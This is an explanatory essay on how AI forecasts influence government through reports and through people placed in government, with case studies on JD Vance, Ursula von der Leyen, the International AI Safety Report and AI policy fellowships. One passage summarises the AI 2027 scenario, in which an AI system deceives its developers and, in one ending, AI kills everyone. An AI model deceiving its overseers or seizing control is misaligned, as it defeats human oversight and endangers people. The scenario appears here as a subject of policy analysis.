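# Documents and people as routes by which AI forecasts influence government

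## What does it mean for a forecast to reach government through documents or through people?

An AI forecast is a claim about what artificial intelligence will be able to do at some future time, or about what will happen as a result. Forecasts commonly take one of three forms, illustrated here with invented examples. The first is a date, as in "AI systems will match human experts at most office work by 2035." The second is a probability, such as a 10% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe before 2050. The third is a scenario, a connected story in which, say, a company automates its own research, a rival state steals the resulting system and both countries cut their safety testing to stay ahead. The forms overlap, since a careful forecaster gives a date with a probability and most scenarios contain dates.

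Governments have an interest in AI forecasts because they must set budgets, export rules and testing requirements now, and the value of those choices depends on what AI will be like years later. A forecast can influence government through two channels. In the document channel, it influences officials who read it, hear a summary of it or are briefed on it. In the personnel channel, it exerts influence through people who work in or for government and hold a forecast-derived view, meaning a belief about AI's future that they took from a forecast. An engineer who concluded from her own work that progress is fast, and later came across a forecast that agreed, does not hold a forecast-derived view.

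### Four steps from a forecast to a decision

On either route, influence has to pass four steps:

1. Exposure: someone meets the forecast, in full or at second hand.
2. Belief: that person takes it to be sound enough to act on.
3. Access: he or she has a hand in a decision on which the forecast bears.
4. Change: the decision comes out differently from how it would have come out without the forecast.

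Suppose a research institute publishes a forecast giving a 60% chance that AI systems will do half of today's office work unaided by the end of 2032. An employment minister who had assumed that nothing of the kind would happen before the 2040s reads the summary, finds the reasoning persuasive and now expects it within the decade. She had planned to approve a retraining fund as a one-year pilot, but orders a five-year programme instead. The forecast could have failed to influence her decision at any step. She might not have read the report, might have dismissed it as hype, or might have lost her post in a reshuffle, or the finance ministry might already have insisted on five years.

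Now suppose the minister never sees the report. Her aide read it as a student, believed it and later joined the ministry. When the minister wants options for the retraining fund, the aide drafts three: a five-year programme, a ten-year programme and a tax credit for employers. The aide leaves out the one-year pilot because it seems pointless to her if so much office work is about to change. The minister picks the five-year programme because it costs least. She makes the same decision as she would have after reading the report, but she couldn't name the report if a journalist asked what had influenced her.

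Each route's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the minister has a 20% chance of reading the report, a 30% chance of believing it if she does, a 90% chance of then having a relevant decision to make, and a 30% chance of deciding differently. The product is about 1.6%. For a student who has already read and believed the forecast, the first two steps are certain. If she has a 5% chance of getting the job that drafts these options and a 30% chance of changing the outcome from there, the product is 1.5%. These figures are made up, so the similarity of the results isn't meaningful. In real cases, though, a document tends to fail early because too few people read and believe it, while a person tends to fail late because she doesn't get the right post. The calculation also covers only one reader and one decision, whereas a report can reach hundreds of officials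 and an aide who stays for five years drafts many options papers.

### What staff, appointees and principals can do

How far a belief spreads through government depends on the job of the person who holds it. The principal is the elected or appointed official with the authority to decide, such as a minister or a senator. Everyone else helps prepare the information that the principal sees.

Aides in the US Congress cannot vote, but they draft bills, prepare questions for hearings and advise members on how to vote. The Congressional Research Service (2004), Congress's in-house research body, lists the staff of member offices and committees alongside members as participants in congressional oversight. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to teach Congress to do its job* says members usually have an aide make their requests to the research service, with a staff director handling very important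 requests and a junior assistant handling the others. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how officials use research, told a class that members read for about ten and a half minutes a day, that their staff usually choose the reading, and that Congress works mostly by talk.

Agency staff write regulations, award grants, draft guidance and apply the law to particular cases. Agencies also lend some mid-career civil servants, called "detailees", to congressional committees to help with legislation and oversight, typically for a year and on the agency's payroll (Mills and Selin, 2017). Committees have needed the help because their own staff shrank by 35% in the House and 15% in the Senate over the two decades before the study. Outside programmes that place fellows in government offices for a fixed term meet some of the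 same need.

Political appointees run agencies for the president who chose them. Within statutory limits, they can start or stop work on a rule, choose among career staff's options, shape budget requests and bring in their own advisers. The president can overrule them, and they usually leave when the president does. An appointee who expects rapid AI progress can therefore set a whole agency to work on it, while a congressional aide with the same expectation can get a question about it into a hearing.

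### What officials do with research

Officials who encounter a forecast and believe it can still use it in different ways. Scholars of evaluation, the study of whether public programmes work, sort the uses of findings into three broad categories. Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* calls these instrumental, conceptual (or "enlightenment") and symbolic. In instrumental use, an official applies a finding directly to a decision, as the minister does when she sets the length of her programme by the forecast's date. In conceptual use, a finding changes how officials think about a problem without leading to any particular action. The minister might begin to regard office automation as a matter for this decade. In symbolic use, officials cite research to support a position they already hold, as when the minister quotes the 60% in a speech for a fund that her party promised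 before the forecast came out.

Weiss argued that conceptual use mattered more than researchers supposed. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* quotes a 1977 article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Ten years later, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, an address to the American Evaluation Association, she divided the uses slightly differently, into warning, guidance, reconceptualisation and mobilisation of support. Guidance is close to instrumental use, reconceptualisation to conceptual use and mobilisation to symbolic use. Warning falls somewhere between these, and it is the function that many AI forecasts most obviously serve.

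Weiss's address also complicates the four steps, because she argued that many decisions have no identifiable moment of choice. Small actions in separate offices close off some options until a policy exists that nobody remembers choosing, and sometimes hiring new people determines what an organisation can do. Officials in that position act on what they already know rather than looking for information. In such cases, a report that arrives in the week of the vote has little influence, while a belief that staff absorbed years earlier may have a good deal. Weiss named the policymaker's own staff as probably the most immediate source of research findings, ahead of commissions, the mass media, interest groups and the "issue networks" of specialists who stay in touch over many years. But she thought the media had an advantage of their own, because a policymaker who sees a study in a major newspaper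 knows that every rival has seen it too, and cannot quietly ignore it.

Symbolic use does not fit the four steps well, because an official can quote a forecast without believing it and after making up her mind. The quotation can still have an indirect effect, since it may persuade undecided colleagues.

The evidence on which use prevails in Congress is mixed. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage, though they also took it seriously as warning and guidance. She saw little sign of reconceptualisation, and in the MIT lecture she called enlightenment much less common in the legislature than in the bureaucracy. A later long-term study of federal policymakers found conceptual use where its researchers might have expected instrumental use, as they discuss in the William T. Grant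 Foundation's *One more take on the conceptual use of research evidence*. The two findings may not conflict, because "conceptual" can cover any use of research as a source of ideas or background, a much broader category than seeing a problem afresh.

Weiss's study of DARE, a programme in which police officers taught American schoolchildren to refuse drugs, suggests how slowly a document can influence policy. Her team interviewed officials in four school districts in each of four states where randomised evaluations had found that DARE made pupils no less likely to use drugs. Some districts kept it anyway, because they valued the contact between children and police or trusted their own experience of the programme. About eight years after the first evaluation results, many had cut it back or stopped it, partly because officials had come to accept the evidence and partly because teenage drug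 use no longer looked like a crisis. Unlike those officials, who had clear findings about a programme they were running, officials who read a forecast have only an argument about events that have not happened.

### Experts as carriers of ideas

Weiss traced where research findings went, while scholars of international relations have traced the experts. Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a special issue of *International Organization*, defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem and what would relieve it, tests for valid knowledge, and a common policy enterprise. When officials are uncertain, often after a shock, they turn to such a network to interpret the problem.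 As members obtain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence becomes institutional and can outlast the crisis that brought them in.

Haas wrote that ideas "would be sterile without carriers". He also quoted the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: "The definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." The aide used that power when she left the one-year pilot off her list.

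Sharing a forecast is not enough to make people an epistemic community. Two officials may both expect AI to do half of office work by 2032 but want opposite policies, one to slow the change and the other to get there first. Haas also set a demanding test for distinguishing an epistemic community from an interest group. Members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if events undermined their causal beliefs. Forecasters who kept pressing for the same measures after their predicted date had passed and their reasoning had failed would not meet this test.

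The personnel channel depends on whether people keep their beliefs once they are inside an institution, and Haas gave evidence on both sides. In the negotiations over the ozone layer, atmospheric scientists employed by industry held to their scientific conclusions against their company's immediate commercial interest. He also cited research that tied professionals' sympathy for their agency's mission to their training, field and personal views. Yet he reported that studies of scientists' effects on American policy had found only slight and passing influence, and that scientists in a bureaucracy are not immune to pressure from it. One school of thought he drew on holds that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already have. He answered that experts whom leaders call in for political reasons sometimes move policy towards goals the leaders never intended. The case studies in his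 volume cannot establish how often this happens, and Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research still looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases.

Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the concept to AI. He took from Cross five conditions under which such a community persuades: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; respected data exist and the experts' goals fit existing institutions; the experts act early or in a technical phase; and they are credible and more united than their opponents. He judged that AI researchers largely met all five, but expected them to have less opportunity for influence as the terms of debate became fixed and the subject more political. His "AI community" is broader than Haas's definition because it includes campaigners and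 some technology workers. Belfield himself belonged to it, as an associate fellow of one of the centres he lists among its achievements. His paper is better evidence that AI specialists had access to government than that they shared one set of beliefs about the future.

### Mixed cases

Forecasts often reach government through both documents and people, probably most commonly when a staffer gives a report to the official they work for. A former aide to the chairman of the Senate's health and education committee, writing for the William T. Grant Foundation, recalls using research in policy memos to the senator, where it informed their thinking without dictating any particular programme. If any competent aide would have passed a report on, most of the effect came from the document, but if only this aide would have, because she already agreed with it, much of the effect came from her.

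An author who briefs a minister works through the document channel, because the author remains outside government. But a briefing, unlike a report, lets the minister hear answers to her objections and judge the person making the claim. Judging the person may matter a good deal, since the committee staff whom Weiss interviewed valued information more when they knew and trusted its source and understood the source's political motives. Once a government appoints the author as an adviser, the author works through the people channel. The two channels can also combine, as they did in the European Commission's expert group on AI. Its 52 members, who came from universities, industry and civil society, took official roles and then wrote ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Belfield reported that a commissioner strongly indicated that forthcoming EU regulation would draw on these documents.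 They were not forecasts, but forecasters can take the same path.

A forecast can also reach government through a reader who changes career. For example, a medical student might read a forecast, give up medicine and, four years later, be drafting AI policy in a ministry where a placement programme found her a job. Her influence on policy depended on both the forecast and her own work, so the forecaster and the programme can each truthfully claim all of it. Adding their claims together would count the same influence twice. The forecast might also get credit for influence it didn't have. If the student and the forecaster both took their views from the same teacher, their agreement comes from the teacher, and the forecast may have changed nothing.

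Forecasters need to distinguish these cases to know whether their work had any effect. If they look only for ministers quoting the report, they will miss the medical student. They will also overstate their influence if they count every official who agrees with the report, because some already held that view. Citations are less useful evidence than they seem, since an aide may draw on the report in an options paper without citing it.

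Whether a funder should choose a report or a fellowship depends on which of the four steps is limiting influence. If the officials who make the relevant decisions have never seen a credible forecast, a report is a cheap way to reach many of them. If many people already accept the forecast but none of them works where the decision is made, another report will do little, while a fellowship provides the missing access. The fellowship adds much less if the fellow would have entered government anyway.

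Anyone can read a published forecast, check its reasoning and later compare it with events, but the assumptions of the person who drafted a minister's options are much harder for citizens to see. Haas noted that many writers worry that handing decisions to a specialist elite limits the public's access to power. That worry applies with more force when the public cannot tell that a specialist view was involved. Officials' former employers and the source of their salaries are not reliable guides to their beliefs, because people in the same organisation disagree and people change their minds. An official's own statements about AI's future are fair evidence of what she believes, and if a government published its options papers, outsiders could see which alternatives had dropped out before the minister chose.

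## When have officials taken an AI forecast straight from a document or public statement?

Politicians seldom name the forecasts they have read, so outsiders have little evidence of when a document has influenced them. Two exceptions came within days of each other in May 2025. US vice-president JD Vance told an interviewer that he had read a particular AI scenario, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a date for human-like AI reasoning in a budget speech. A civil liberties group later used EU transparency rules to ask where her date had come from.

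### JD Vance and *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work on governance at OpenAI. In the scenario, a US company automates its own research and by the end of 2027 has AI far more capable than any person. Chinese spies steal one of its models early on, and a Chinese rival stays a couple of months behind. Then the company's researchers find signs that their newest system is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee keeps using the system for fear of losing to China, and the AI systems eventually kill everyone. In the other, the committee slows down to build a system that people can check, while the president protects the American lead by pooling other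 US companies' computing power.

The columnist Ross Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo about all this on his New York Times podcast, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. A few days later he interviewed Vance, who was in Rome for Pope Leo XIV's inaugural Mass. They met in the US Embassy to the Vatican, as Douthat recounts in *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, and talked mostly about religion, immigration and the courts. AI came up near the end, according to the episode listing for *Interesting Times with Ross Douthat*.

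Vance said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest but had not listened to the episode. Douthat asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be slipping out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because if China did not also pause, Americans could find themselves at the mercy of Chinese-controlled AI.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not recommend a pause in the scenario. They wrote that they were aiming for predictive accuracy, left policy proposals for later work and warned readers not to take the slowdown ending as their advice. So Vance had no recommendation to accept or reject. But in the ending where everyone dies, the committee carries on because of the same worry he voiced. He could have read the whole scenario closely and still concluded that a one-sided pause would be dangerous, because its Chinese rival steals American models and trails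 by two months.

People who hoped the scenario would win support for slowing down have disagreed about how to judge the exchange. Some call it a failure because Vance had read a detailed account of a race that ends in disaster and still spoke of a pause mainly as something that might help China. Others note that policymakers in Washington have treated new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade. They think it is progress for a vice-president to leave the possibility of a pause open at all, and that few pieces of writing achieve that much.

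The exchange is weak evidence either way about whether the scenario influenced Vance, because Douthat brought up the pause and nobody knows what Vance would have answered before he read the scenario. The closest baseline is his speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, two months before *AI 2027* appeared, in which he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. "I don't know" sounds softer than that, but a speech warning foreign governments against regulation and a long conversation with a columnist call for different tones. In a later interview that The Daily Wire reported, Vance again argued that America had to stay competitive with China, while also keeping AI from becoming a tool for social harm.

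Vance himself confirmed his exposure to the scenario, the first of the four steps, but he did not say who gave it to him or whether he read all of it. It is doubtful that he believed it. He took the loss of control seriously enough to discuss it, but he did not endorse the 2027 date. In the same interview he played down mass unemployment by pointing out that bank tellers had survived the cash machine, which is hard to reconcile with a scenario in which AI overtakes people at almost everything within a few years. His office gives him access to decisions. On the last step, change, no public record ties any of his decisions to the scenario.

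### Von der Leyen's budget speech

Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, argued for a more flexible long-term budget. She said the EU commits 90% of the money at the outset and that its flexible instruments are worth less than 4%. Her first example of why this was too rigid was AI. When the EU negotiated the current budget, she said, "we" had thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year." She then said that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget cycle, and moved on to storms, floods and heatwaves.

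She was therefore using the forecast to show how quickly forecasts go out of date. Her case for flexibility did not depend on it. The argument would have been much the same if she had said 2035 instead of 2026, and the pandemic and the energy crisis, which she had already mentioned, also supported it.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group that also campaigns on technology, asked the Commission for the documents behind the sentence. The Commission took about three months to answer, according to *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), published by the Italian news site L'Indipendente. It said the estimate came from its departments' professional knowledge and from scientific literature, and it cited four people. Three run companies that profit from high expectations of AI: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia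 and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fourth was Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Montreal. In *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, Combs (2025) also reported that the Commission had supplied the sources and quotations behind the sentence.

These four had forecast different things. Amodei wrote in an October 2024 essay that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer. Huang said in early 2024 that AI might pass any human test within five years. Bengio had suggested in 2023 that superhuman AI was probably five to twenty years away. Of these public estimates, only Amodei's has a date near von der Leyen's "next year", and he had offered it as the early end of a range. If the Commission did draw on that essay, someone dropped his qualification before the speech.

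Press accounts of the disclosure identify sources for the claim but not the person who proposed it, and the names listed are consistent with several explanations. A speechwriter may have looked for a striking example, a policy department may have supplied one, or von der Leyen may have heard the idea from an executive and asked staff to find support for it. In the first two cases, a member of staff would have taken the forecast from a document and passed it on to her.

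It is also uncertain whether anyone at the Commission consulted the list before the speech. The ICCL noticed that at least one link in the Commission's answer had come from ChatGPT. It complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, that the Commission had not disclosed its use of the tool. A spokesperson replied that staff used AI in their daily work under guidelines and always with human oversight, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. An official may have used ChatGPT to find references when the records request arrived, in which case that part of the list would be a justification assembled after the speech. The link may instead have been in the original speech file since May.

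The Commission had already published a similar expectation before the speech, in its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025, a programme to expand European computing capacity. It expected the next generation of leading models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AI with roughly human breadth. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, quote the sentence as proof that industry speculation has entered policy. The passage they quote gives no source for the claim. But it suggests that Commission staff already accepted the premise of rapid progress by the spring, so von der Leyen need not have taken the idea from any one executive.

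On 10 November 2025 the ICCL published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract her statement. MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) counted 73 signatories, and two of the critics, Shrishak and Birhane, reported that the number passed 200 within a week. The signatories dismissed the executives' remarks as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" (quoted in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, 2025). They also asked her to scrutinise companies' claims and seek independent scientific advice. More broadly, they worried that if the Commission repeated industry claims, it would find it harder to regulate the companies making them and to judge their products when buying them. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, they held that no empirical data supported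 a prediction of imminent human-level reasoning.

The letter's strongest point is about procedure. The head of a public institution stated an expectation as the institution's own, and when asked for its basis, the institution cited three people who sell AI or the chips it runs on. But the signatories left Bengio, the only person on the list who does not fit their description, out of their account of the disclosure. A commercial interest is a reason to check a forecast, but does not by itself make it wrong. Executives may have an incentive to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased systems that academics don't.

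The Commission did not retract the statement in its reply to the press. A spokesperson told RTÉ, in *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was outpacing older forecasts, and that responsible planning meant preparing for different scenarios. This is just about consistent with the speech, because von der Leyen's word was "approach", and a system can approach human reasoning without reaching it. Most listeners would have heard a stronger claim. The wording is also too vague for any test result to show whether she was right about 2026.

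The disclosure shows that the Commission could point to these forecasts, but not whether she had come across any of them herself. Her "we expect" is a public statement of belief, which her spokesperson then weakened. She was clearly in a position to influence the EU's long-term budget, since the Commission proposes it. But no document indicates that the budget proposal, which followed in July 2025, would have been less flexible without the line about AI.

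### A report that governments commissioned

Von der Leyen had already quoted an outside text on AI in her State of the Union address of September 2023. It was a one-sentence statement, published that May by the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, in which several hundred researchers and executives called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no date or probability, and is a forecast only in the sense that it treats extinction as possible. But she put it to more definite use than her 2025 line, because she went on to propose an expert body for AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, through which scientists assess climate research for governments.

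Two months later, governments at the UK's Bletchley Park summit commissioned something similar, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Britain had announced the summit before she spoke, so the speech may have had nothing to do with it. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, each shortly before an international AI summit. Nearly a hundred experts worked on the first full edition. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of a panel that advised on it, and a British government institute provided the secretariat. The experts controlled the content and made no policy recommendations.

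This arrangement changes the first of the four steps more than the others. Kokotajlo had to hope that somebody in the White House would read *AI 2027*, whereas Bengio's team can count on readers in government because governments asked for the report and their nominees comment on drafts. Ministers may still not read it. Governments can also sponsor the report without accepting its conclusions, since the published text includes a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent their views.

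Its forecasts are also much harder to use in a speech. The January 2025 edition gives no date for human-level AI. It concluded that capabilities might advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and that experts disagreed about which to expect. It was more definite about computing power. If trends held, some developers would be training models with about 100 times as much as the largest models of 2023 by the end of 2026, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. The report's main message to officials is an "evidence dilemma" that doesn't settle when to legislate: early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but a government that waits for firm evidence may act too late.

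Such a document takes time to produce, which is a problem in a fast-moving field. In December 2024, after the writers had finished the text of the first edition, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about the results. From October 2025 his team also issued short updates between editions.

California offers one of the clearer trails from the international report to a law. After vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on regulating the most capable models. Their report, published in June 2025, cites the international report and uses its evidence on risks. In September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's opening findings refer to the academics' work. These references don't show that the international report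 changed the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced the earlier, stricter bill in February 2024, before even the interim version of the international report existed. If the international report had an effect, it was probably to help a hesitant Newsom accept a milder version of what Wiener already wanted.

Bengio's role in EU policy also makes it hard to treat the report as an example of influence by document alone. He chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Officials working on the code could read his report or ask him directly. Where the report and the code agree, the reason may be that he worked on both.

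### Forecasts in hearings, bills and official reports

When a witness gives a forecast at a hearing, the record shows that the members present were exposed to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the House select committee on competition with China in June 2025 that his company expected transformative AI systems around the end of 2026. He used the date to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and more federal testing of AI models. Anthropic had given the White House much the same forecast in writing that March, in response to the administration's request for comments on its AI Action Plan. The plan, published in July, supports both export controls and government evaluation of models but gives no date for the arrival of human-level AI. Officials may have rejected the forecast, or accepted it and seen no advantage in publishing it. They may also have favoured those policies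 for other reasons, as many people in Washington did.

Officials have taken up forecasts about jobs more readily. In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That October the Democratic staff of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, working for Senator Bernie Sanders, quoted his warning in a report on automation. They also asked ChatGPT to assess occupations, and used its answers to estimate that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The report recommended a 32-hour week, among other measures. The forecast cannot have given Sanders that idea, because he had introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in March 2024, more than a year before Amodei's interview. This makes the report an unusually clear case of symbolic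 use.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, used the same unemployment range in November 2025, when he and the Democrat Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report job losses caused by AI. Hawley credited the figure to "experts" without naming Amodei, but the matching numbers make it likely that his office got the range from Amodei's interview or from coverage of it. The forecast may not have prompted the bill, since layoffs were already in the news. A reporting requirement does suit an uncertain forecast, because if it worked, it would give Congress data to check Amodei's prediction.

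Officials sometimes draw on an executive's authority more than on any dated claim. Shrishak and Birhane criticise a speech on digital sovereignty in which Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, declared that machines now surpass human intelligence and spoke approvingly of Huang. Wildberger was describing the present, so there is no forecast to trace. It is also unclear from the speech whether he got his view from Huang or already held it.

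## What do AI policy fellowships bring into Congress and federal agencies?

An outside organisation can pay someone to work in a government office instead of publishing a forecast and hoping that officials read it. Sponsors of policy fellowships have done this openly for decades. They recruit people with specialist knowledge, pay them for about a year and help them find a place with a member of Congress, a committee or a federal agency. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026), a list for people who want such posts, includes schemes for geologists, military veterans and specialists in ageing. It also includes the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit that places experts in AI and biotechnology.

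Horizon is controversial because its first funder has long worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and critics suspect that the fellows bring that worry into government. If the critics are right, a fellowship is an efficient way to influence government through people, because the sponsor can choose who gets access.

### From application to placement

The Horizon Institute for Public Service says it made its first placements in 2022. According to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*, more than 80 fellows had taken full-time posts by early 2026, and Horizon was preparing another 35, its largest cohort. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026) includes Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort, which describes each stage of the process.

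University careers offices pass the call for applications on to students. Notices have also appeared on websites where people already discuss AI risk. *2026 Horizon Fellowship* is listed under "AI safety & policy" on a website for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Parts of the movement give priority to preventing human extinction. *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* is a post on LessWrong, a forum whose users have argued about advanced AI for well over a decade.

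Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and complete a short paid work test. Horizon looks for evidence that they know a technology well, whether from a job, a degree, research or private study. It does not ask for policy experience. Past fellows include engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors.

Horizon's fellows train remotely from January to March while keeping their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting specialists. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and the offices choose whom to take. Horizon says that nearly every fellow finds a place and that most receive several offers.

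Horizon pays the salary once the placement begins. For 2027 the rates are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows, a new grade for people with twelve or more years of experience. Everyone also gets $17,000 in place of benefits. Junior fellows serve six months and may work only at think tanks. Fellows and senior fellows serve a year, can also work in Congress or the executive branch, and may renew for a second term. Restricting junior fellows to think tanks would probably have ruled out the placement of a 2025 economics graduate who describes in Washington and Lee University's *W&L Outcomes* how he went straight from his degree to the House Energy and Commerce Committee through Horizon.

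The host directs the fellow's work, which is much like that of any other policy aide. An early web page about the fellowship listed tasks such as drafting legislation and explaining technology to members of Congress. Horizon says over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time jobs in policy and government, including at the State Department and the Pentagon. In 2026 it also advertised the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which places people with government or policy experience in executive branch offices as soon as possible.

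Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, gave Horizon its initial $2.9 million. The grantmaker's main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy individuals, has added millions more. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to a profile by fundsforNGOs, a website for grant-seekers. That policy still allows gifts from individuals who made their fortunes in technology or hold shares in AI companies.

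### Three other models

TechCongress is older and works only in Congress. In 2013 its founder, Travis Moore, was an aide to Representative Henry Waxman and had to advise him how to vote on a bill about sharing information on cyber threats. Moore described the experience in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021) and repeated a Washington saying, "personnel is policy". He modelled the programme on a fellowship that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill. It had made 140 placements by early 2026, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*.

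TechCongress arranges placements faster than Horizon does. After orientation in January, its staff send every fellow's biography to congressional offices, and interviews and offers follow over about two and a half weeks. Supervisors do not have to report back to TechCongress, according to its *How to host a fellow*. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports that 15 technologists in the 2026 class are advising on subjects including AI, data privacy, export controls and energy.

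The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, trains mid-career staff from Congress and the administration through its Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. It also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, the foundation's Samuel Hammond says that aides often come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something about AI.

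GovAI, a research institute that began at Yale in 2016, runs a seasonal fellowship and the US AI Policy Program in Washington. The fellowship is a full-time, three-month course for people starting careers in AI policy, and took 13 fellows in autumn 2025 and 17 in summer 2026. The US AI Policy Program is part-time and admits people who already work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks. GovAI (2026) reported in November that three groups had completed the part-time programme and a fourth would finish in December.

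Horizon and TechCongress add a person to an office, so a forecast could spread there through what the fellow already believes. The conservative fellowship and GovAI's part-time programme add no one, so they could influence policy only by changing what serving staff know or believe.

### Who may pay the salary?

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and approved nonprofits while the home organisation goes on paying them. Congressional offices rely on their own chambers' ethics rules instead, though press accounts usually trace fellows' salaries in both Congress and the executive branch to the Act.

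The House generally forbids private money for official business and treats free labour as a form of money, but it makes an exception for fellowships. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) reprints a 1990 letter that sets out the exception. The programme must mainly benefit the fellow's education and must not give special interests an undue advantage. Members may not raise funds for a programme that places fellows in their own offices, and they should not give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor. The committee defines a fellow as someone in a mid-career programme whose usual employer keeps paying them. Horizon does not fit this definition neatly, because it starts paying people only when their placements begin, but the committee separately allows sponsors to pay interns on educational programmes.

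In the Senate, the supervising senator decides whether a fellowship is mainly educational, as the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) explains in a guide for office administrators. The office must also file a form when the fellow starts, every quarter, and when the fellow leaves, stating who pays the fellow and how much. The public can inspect this form, the Senate Ethics Committee's *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has asked the House to adopt public disclosure too, in *Congress Amend House Rules on Congressional Fellows*.

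Conflict-of-interest rules are stricter in agencies than in Congress. Unlike congressional staff, a person on loan to an agency is subject to the criminal law that bars executive branch officials from acting on matters in which they or their employer have a financial interest.

The congressional rules define education generously, since an office usually wants a fellow because it has work to do. In the Senate, the person who judges whether a placement is educational also receives the free labour. TechCongress takes the educational purpose seriously enough that it won't give an office fellows in consecutive years, so that they don't replace a paid employee. The rules also cover the sponsor but not the sponsor's donors, so a Senate form for a Horizon fellow would presumably name Horizon but not its donor Open Philanthropy.

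### The dispute of 2023

The argument over Horizon began in earnest in October 2023 with Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Congress was starting to consider AI legislation, and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was working on it with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who with Josh Hawley had proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come directly from OpenAI. Other Horizon fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, three federal departments and several think tanks.

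The article gives more detail about where the fellows worked than about what they did there. Photographs showed two of them, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich, at a closed Senate forum with technology executives. Young's fellow specialised in biosecurity, and his office said the fellow had little to do with AI policy. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a 2022 law that funds chip factories and research, and the committee had since hired the fellow full-time. The Science Committee said its fellow worked on AI under the direction of policy staff, and Heinrich's office also stressed that senior aides supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Rounds's office did not reply.

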